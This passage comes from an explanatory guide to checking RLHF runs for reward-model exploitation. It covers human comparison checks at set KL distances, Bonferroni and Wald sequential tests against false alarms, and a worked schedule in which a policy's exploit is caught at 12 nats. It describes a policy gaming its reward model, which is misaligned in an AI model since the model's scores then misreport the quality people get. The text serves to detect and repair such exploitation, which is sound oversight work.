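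The team then trains a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together, holding out some pairs from the failed check. Before any further reinforcement learning, it repeats the usual tests on ordinary pairs and old adversarial cases, and checks that the new model's predicted win rates on the held-out pairs match people's choices. If the model still predicts an 88% win rate where people chose the output 71% of the time, the repair has not worked.

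The original starting policy is the safest place to begin the next run. Restarting from the last accepted checkpoint would save computing time, but Wolf and colleagues did not test that option, and the checkpoint may already have begun to develop an exploit that people could not yet detect. In the meantime, the last accepted checkpoint is the best available version of the policy. If the new run fails at about the same distance, the team may do better to stop just short of that distance than to run another round, especially after the third.

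### False alarms over many checks

A test at the 5% level wrongly fails a sound policy one time in 20. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of planned checks. With ten checks, each one uses a level of 0.5%, and the chance of any false alarm stays just below 5%. Each check then needs about 70% more comparisons to keep the same chance of detecting a real problem. The team could allow a higher false-alarm rate for late checks, when exploitation is more likely, as long as it sets the levels in advance and they still add up to 5%.

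Repeating only the failed checks requires fewer comparisons. If the team acts only when two separate samples both fail at the 5% level, a sound policy has a 0.25% chance of failing each check, or about 2.5% over ten checks. But a real problem must also be detected twice. If each sample detects it 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time. A larger second sample makes up for part of this, and the team has to collect it only after a first failure.

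Missing a problem is less serious when checks are frequent. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting a persistent exploit, the chance that three checks in a row miss it is only 0.8%. This favors strict significance levels for routine checks, except near the end of a run, when there may be no later check to catch a problem.

Looking at the results before a check is finished also causes false alarms. If a team looks after every 20 comparisons and stops as soon as the result seems bad, it has several chances to be misled by a streak of losses. A sequential test accounts for these repeated looks. In the version Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team keeps a running total that compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far.

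For pairs with a reward gap of 1, the first hypothesis could be that people choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, as the reward model predicts. The second could be that they do so only 55% of the time. Each comparison then changes the total by

- log(0.55/0.73) = −0.28, if people choose the higher-scoring output
- log(0.45/0.27) = +0.51, if they choose the other one

The check fails if the total reaches log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and passes if it drops to log(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. These limits keep false alarms to roughly 5% and missed problems to 20%. Six wins in a row are enough to pass, while 10 wins and 11 losses lead to a failure. On average, the test needs roughly 20 comparisons if the reward model is right and 26 if the true rate is 55%. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 41.

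A sequential test corrects only for repeated looks at the data within one check. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm across ten checks to 5%, the team would replace 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula for the first limit, which raises that limit to 5.08. Each check should also use new prompts, because reusing the same unusual prompts can cause the same false alarm each time.

### One possible schedule

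The following schedule is an untested example with assumed numbers. A team expects its policy to move about 25 nats and plans at most ten checks, so it uses the 0.5% significance level for each. Reviewers need five minutes per pair or answer.

| When | What people review | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Pairs of starting-policy outputs with a reward gap of about 2, to test the reviewers | 200 | 17 |
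| At 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats | Pairs in which the current policy's output scores about 2 points above the starting policy's | 100 each time | 8 each time |
| At 9 and 25 nats | The current policy's wrong answers to questions with known answers | 34 each time | 3 each time |
| Early, if the share of flagged outputs rises from 5% to 10%, or if the policy invents details in 10 percentage points more of the probes | The same kind of pairs as in the regular checks | 100 | 8 |
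| After a failed check | The same kind of pairs, with new prompts | 100 | 8 |

If seven days pass without a check, the team runs one anyway. Without any alarms or failures, the reviews take about 64 hours.

In the first test, reviewers choose the higher-scoring output 88% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. A later check therefore fails if they choose the current policy's output in 78 or fewer of 100 pairs. If the true rate has dropped to 75%, the check has about an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

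At 1, 4 and 9 nats, people choose the current policy's output 90, 87 and 84 times, and the team accepts all three checkpoints. At 12 nats, the share of flagged outputs passes 10%, so the team runs the next check early instead of waiting for 16 nats. The current policy wins 71 times in that check and 73 times in a repeat with new prompts. The team pauses the run and keeps the checkpoint from 9 nats as its best version. It reads the failed pairs, finds an exploit, and collects 2,000 new comparisons from checkpoints between 4 and 12 nats. It then adds them to the old data, retrains the reward model, and restarts the run from the original starting policy.

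By the pause, reviewers have spent 61 hours, including three on the wrong answers at 9 nats. The new labels take another 167 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, the 228 hours cost about $9,100, not counting computing time. Skipping two of the three checks that the policy passed would have saved only 17 hours.
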